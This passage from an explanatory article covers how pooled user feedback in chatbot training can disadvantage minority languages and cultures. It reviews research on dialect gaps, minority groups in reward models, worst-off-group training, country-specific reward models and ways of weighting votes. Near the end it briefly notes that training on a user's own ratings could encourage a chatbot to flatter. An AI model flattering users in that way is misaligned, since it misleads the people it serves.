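| Reward model's scores for equally good Croatian and English answers to one prompt | English higher | English higher, if the model treats Croatian as a sign of poor quality | No consistent difference |
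| Result of retraining without thumbs data | Croatian returns | Croatian returns but is still poor | Croatian is still missing |

The fluent readers matter most because the first two explanations can produce the same ratings and reward scores. They should read the answers without knowing how users rated them. Language identification software may confuse Croatian with Serbian or Bosnian, so Croatian speakers should also check the initial count.

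Anyone can do part of this by sending the same Croatian prompts to every version of the model that is still available and asking Croatian speakers to read the replies. OpenAI has the ratings, the reward model and the means to retrain the chatbot.

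## Training experiments with pooled and separate rewards

OpenAI could test the Croatian story by retraining ChatGPT without thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but outside researchers can't. They can train smaller models on feedback from groups they choose and measure which groups the resulting models serve. They can also compare the versions that developers release at different stages of training.

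### Dialects and opinions before and after training

Chatbot training usually starts with example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and continues with preferences between answers (preference tuning). Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine openly available models at different stages of training, including four finished chatbots.

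One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had the models supply the word. Before fine-tuning, the models got about 5% to 8% right in every dialect. Fine-tuning raised the scores by different amounts (in percentage points):

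| Model after supervised fine-tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning significantly raised the American score in one of these two models and had no significant effect in the other, so it contributed little, and most of the gap came from the example answers.

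Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 245 survey questions and compared the answers with those of people in seven countries. The table shows how much more one model agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries, in percentage points:

| Compared with | Llama 2 before either stage | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

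The other models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

This is good evidence that the whole training process moved models toward American opinions, but weak evidence that human ratings did. Three of the four chatbots learned from preferences that GPT-4 supplied. Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, but its developers had not released the version trained only on example answers, so the effect of the ratings can't be separated from that of the example answers.

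A biased reward model also doesn't always produce a biased chatbot. The reward model used to train one of the four, Starling, gave higher scores to answers that favored the United States than to answers that favored almost any other country. Its ranking of 21 countries closely matched the opinions of American adults in Gallup polls (correlations of 0.93 and 0.85 with two surveys). Yet the Starling chatbot's ranking barely resembled the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model's country preferences had little influence.

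The example answers also affected performance in other languages. The developers of one chatbot, Tülu 2, had intended to train it on English, but about 13% of its example answers were in other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. However, only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and its Bengali score fell by 8.2% on a test of finding answers in a passage.

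### A minority in simulated feedback

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, controlled the size of each group directly. They used GPT-4 to generate the choices of two groups of users with different preferences, trained one reward model on the mixture, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices. In this table, the last column, calculated from the published results, weights each group by its share of users:

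| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With ten majority users for each minority user, the model's accuracy for the minority was below the 50% expected from guessing. Its average accuracy per user was the same as with equal groups, so a company that checked only that average would miss the minority's low accuracy.

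Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a chatbot trained on a single reward must serve a group less well than it could. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks. They assumed that the reward model can't tell the groups apart.

### Adjusting ratings within a language

The simplest remedy addresses differences in rating level rather than taste. The company calculates the average score for each prompt language and subtracts it from every score in that language, so each Portuguese answer is compared with the Portuguese average. In the earlier example, the language with 70% positive ratings got 83% of the places in the training data, and the one with 40% got the rest. After the adjustment, each would get half.

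This adjustment needs only the prompt's language, which software can usually detect. Its main drawback, as with centering in surveys, is that it removes real differences in quality along with differences in strictness. Averages are also unreliable for languages with few ratings. If 8 of 20 ratings are positive, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The adjustment treats Spanish speakers from Mexico and Spain as one group.

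Comparisons don't need this adjustment. Instructions to raters can also help keep a chatbot from drifting into another language, although ordinary users get no such instructions. For Nvidia's dataset, Wang and colleagues told their multilingual raters to penalize answers in the wrong language, which would discourage a chatbot from answering Croatian questions in English.

### Equal weight per group

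A developer can stop a large group from dominating by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its group supplied. If one group supplies 9,900 comparisons and another supplies 100, each comparison from the small group counts 99 times as much as one from the large group.

Upweighting a small group magnifies its raters' errors as well as their preferences. If the group gets half the total weight, a careless rater who supplied 20 of its 100 comparisons would control 10% of the total. The method also needs a group label for every rater, and it can't help groups that are equal in size but differ in how hard their preferences are to learn.

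*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated that last limit with 300 artificial comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, equal weighting performed nearly as well as the best method tested. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, equal weighting changed nothing because the weights were already equal.

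### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method that gives priority to whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst. They took the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should raise the welfare of its worst-off members as far as possible. Their method does not need group labels, because it first sorts users by their choices:

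1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each user to the model that best predicts all of that user's choices.
3. Retrain each model on its assigned users, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group whose reward model gives the current chatbot the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the chatbot to raise that score, then repeat steps 4 and 5.

In step 2, suppose a user has made three choices. One model gave those choices probabilities of 70%, 60% and 80%, and another gave them 40%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 34% for the first model and 6% for the second, so the user joins the first model's group. With only one choice, the comparison might be 60% against 50%, which is weak evidence.

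In the experiment, the method sorted all 60 simulated training users correctly after four rounds, but real users provide far less evidence. Among Google's developers, there was about one rating for every two people in nine weeks.

The researchers then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original model's on 50 prompts, using three pairs of groups. The first figure in each cell is for the majority and the second is for the minority:

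| Pair of groups | One reward, 10 to 1 | One reward, 1 to 1 | Worst-off group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

With a single reward and ten majority users for each minority user, the trained model's answers suited the minority less than the untrained model's did. The users in the last column's experiment seem to have been evenly divided, so the fairer comparison for its much better results is the middle column. Compared with that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, any one of these gains could be due to chance, though all three are positive.

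The groups' wishes may also be compatible. In a smaller test with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. Real groups may be harder to satisfy together, because a letter can't be both blunt and courteous.

Ramesh and colleagues add known group labels to the prompt so that the model can answer each group differently. Training raises a group's weight whenever the model predicts that group's choices badly. In a simplified version, two groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.8 and 0.4, and each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.5 × loss). The first group's share rises to 55% after one round and, if the losses stay the same, to 88% after ten.

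The experiment used survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and the small model Gemma-2B. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in the country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved the result for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served countries were the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so giving more weight to small groups would not have helped it.

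Both methods must identify the worst-off group, and neither has a fully reliable way to do it. Adding one point to every score from one group's reward model changes none of its predicted preferences but can change which group seems worst off under the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. Prediction loss avoids this problem but penalizes disagreement within a group. A group split evenly on every question has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts, while a group that agrees 90% of the time can reach 0.33. Training would keep giving weight to the divided group even when its loss could go no lower.

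Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and offer a setting to balance the two. According to *MPO* (2025), the method of Chakraborty and colleagues takes a lot of compute because it requires several reward models and further reinforcement learning, and competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Separate reward models for seven countries

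A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group. To avoid wastefully training each one from scratch, *PAFO* first trains a model on everyone's data and then continues training a copy on each minority's data.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did something similar for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They used comparisons from PRISM, the 75-country dataset, and held back 15% of the participants for testing. The table shows the average share of choices that each kind of reward model predicted correctly. The last column includes only choices that contradicted the shared model:

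| Reward model | All choices | Choices that contradict the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model without country data | 58.6% | – |
| Tuned on all of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Tuned only on comparisons that contradict the shared model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Tuned with the researchers' filter and weights | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on a country's unusual choices taught the model those choices but made it worse than guessing overall, since people in different countries also agree on a great deal. The best method overall removes many of the comparisons that the shared model already predicts and gives less weight to those that strongly contradict it. In one version of the formula, a comparison has a weight of 0.37 if the shared model scored the rejected answer one point higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the gap was three points.

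This limits the influence of both mistaken ratings and strongly held minority tastes. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp disagreement can be either an error or a cultural difference. Their best model predicted only 29% of the choices that contradicted the shared model.

The benefit also varied by country. Ordinary tuning raised accuracy from 51.6% to 60.9% in Mexico but lowered it from 64.1% to 61.8% in South Africa. The study left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which supplied more than 40% of PRISM's 1,500 participants, so its test set averaged fewer than 20 people per country. A few unusual people could account for a two-point change.

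Separate reward models require a group label for each rater and enough comparisons from each group. To use them, the company must also know each user's group during the chat. This can be unclear, since a Chilean living in Canada could reasonably belong to either country's group. The company must then either train a separate chatbot for each group or make one chatbot respond to the group label.

### Preferences of Chinese, Arab and Japanese raters

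Other researchers have collected new preferences instead of dividing an existing dataset. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers rated how well answers from nine models suited Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. The dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers. The researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one, which largely cancels out a strict rater's habit of giving low scores.

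Four models were trained on these pairs, and GPT-4o scored their answers to 150 test questions per culture from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
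| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Larger sets of general preferences often helped less. Three of them lowered Gemma's score on Chinese culture to between 6.13 and 6.38. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preferences can help. Mistral's results fit that explanation, but Llama started with the second-lowest score in all three cultures and gained the most in each.

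On the Japanese evaluation, a version of Llama with additional training on Japanese text scored 5.69, compared with 2.63 without it. Training on Japanese preferences then raised the score to 6.01. The gain from text was several times larger, which shows that a lack of knowledge can matter much more than a lack of preference training.

The study found that models answered questions about a local culture best after training on a mixture of local and foreign topics. Native speakers of the local language did the rating for both kinds of topic, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company pools raters from different cultures.

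### Country models built from survey answers

Survey data covers many more countries than preference datasets do. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converted survey answers into about 500,000 synthetic preferences for 20 countries, using 100 respondents per country. A language model received each respondent's demographic details and answers to a group of related questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are. It then wrote a realistic request, an answer that fit the person's values, and an answer that conflicted with them.

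The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the versions on dilemmas based on GLOBE, the study of leadership, and compared the results with each country's GLOBE scores. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India. Just telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, a change that was not statistically significant.

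In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose between an adapted model's answer and another model's. The table gives the estimated chance that they chose the adapted one:

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset | 62% | 52% (not significant) | – | 57% (not significant) |

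The first comparison had 104 participants and the second 72. Participants chose the answer that was more typical of values in their country, which may not be the answer they preferred. The researchers also used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, which probably made the differences easier to notice than in ordinary chats.

The adapted models remained much alike, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, although another training method preserved 30%. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that gives everyone their country's typical view risks stereotyping them.

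*PLURAL* also shows why language is a poor proxy for culture. All its preferences are in English, yet the researchers could use them to identify a respondent's country, out of five, 78% of the time, against 20% by chance. They also cite earlier work in which models built for local languages were fluent but still reflected American values. A company that sorts feedback only by language would miss differences between Nigerian and American English speakers, and a chatbot that learns fluent Hindi from ratings may still not reflect what Indians value.

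### Personalization

A company could also learn each person's preferences instead of sorting people into groups. Oh and colleagues describe two methods for this. PAL represents a user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. A user might be 70% like people who want direct answers and 30% like people who want courteous ones, so the model has to learn only these proportions for each user. VPL compresses a user's preferences into a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an additional input.

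Neither method needs a country or language label, but both need choices linked to an individual. The company must therefore store each person's rating history, and most people will have almost none. Someone who has never rated an answer gets the average user's preferences, which brings back the problem of pooling. Oh and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data or preferences between images, and have reported averages across users instead of results by population. A method could improve the average while working badly for users in one country.

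Learning from a user's own ratings could also encourage flattery, because the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. A group-level reward at least averages over many people, so it depends less on how much any one of them likes to be flattered.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Most of these experiments relied on simulated users, paid raters or surveys, none of which shows who would have chosen to press a feedback button. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to organic feedback by using conversations from WildChat. Based on users' messages, GPT-4 labeled about 12% of 88,920 conversations as containing dissatisfaction and about 5% as containing satisfaction. When an answer displeased a user, the model wrote a new one with the complaint in view and was trained to favor the new answer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of real user requests from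 48.7 to 51.7.

The paper gives no results by country or language for this test, but the method suggests how complaints could affect groups. It replaces a bad answer with another answer to the same request, so if Croatian users complained more readily, more Croatian conversations would enter the training data, but this alone would not make Croatian answers score lower than English ones. A group that complained twice as often about equally bad answers would supply twice as many examples, and training would concentrate on its requests. This would benefit groups that complain readily and disadvantage those that put up with bad answers quietly. GPT-4 may also miss dissatisfaction that people express indirectly, which could further disadvantage the quieter groups.

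### One vote per rating, per user or per group

Every method that combines feedback gives some weight to each group. Suppose a chatbot can write direct or courteous letters for users in three countries that share a language, and it can't tell the countries apart:

| | Users | Ratings | Prefer direct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 6,000 | 80% |
| Country B | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
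| Country C | 100 | 100 | 75% |

Direct letters get 63% of the vote when ratings are weighted equally, 43% when users are, and 62% when countries are. Courteous letters are therefore preferred only when each user has equal weight.

Companies that pool feedback count each rating equally by default, which requires no information about who gave the rating. One argument for this is that people who rate often tend to use the chatbot more, so the result matters more to them. But how often people rate also depends on their willingness to click and how often the company asks. With equal counting, users in B would get the letters they like less because they rate less often, even though they outnumber users in A three to one.

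Giving each user an equal vote removes that advantage. The company can do this by splitting each person's vote evenly across their ratings, which requires it to recognize accounts but not countries. Users who never rate still have no vote unless the company lets similar users represent them, which requires group labels and assumes that silent users want the same things as those who rate. A deeper objection is that a chatbot that writes badly in a language attracts few users in it, so they have few votes to improve it with.

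Giving each group an equal vote protects small groups from this cycle. It also directs effort where a little data may help a lot, as the few non-English examples did for Tülu 2. But a user in C would count 30 times as much as one in B. The result also depends on where the company draws the boundaries. If it divided B into three regions with the same tastes, the vote for direct letters would fall from 62% to 49%, and courteous letters would win.

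If the worst-off country came first, the chatbot would write each kind of letter half the time, and half of the users in every country would get the letter they prefer. By comparison, 30% of users in B would get their preferred letter if all letters were direct, and 20% in A would if all were courteous. This rule is the fairest to whichever country would otherwise lose, but A and C would both lose a result that suits most of their users.

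If the chatbot knew each user's country, it could write direct letters for A and C and courteous ones for B. Then 80%, 70% and 75% of users would get the letter they prefer, whichever unit of weight the company chose. The minority in each country would still get the letter they don't prefer, and C's 100 ratings might be too few to show what its users want.
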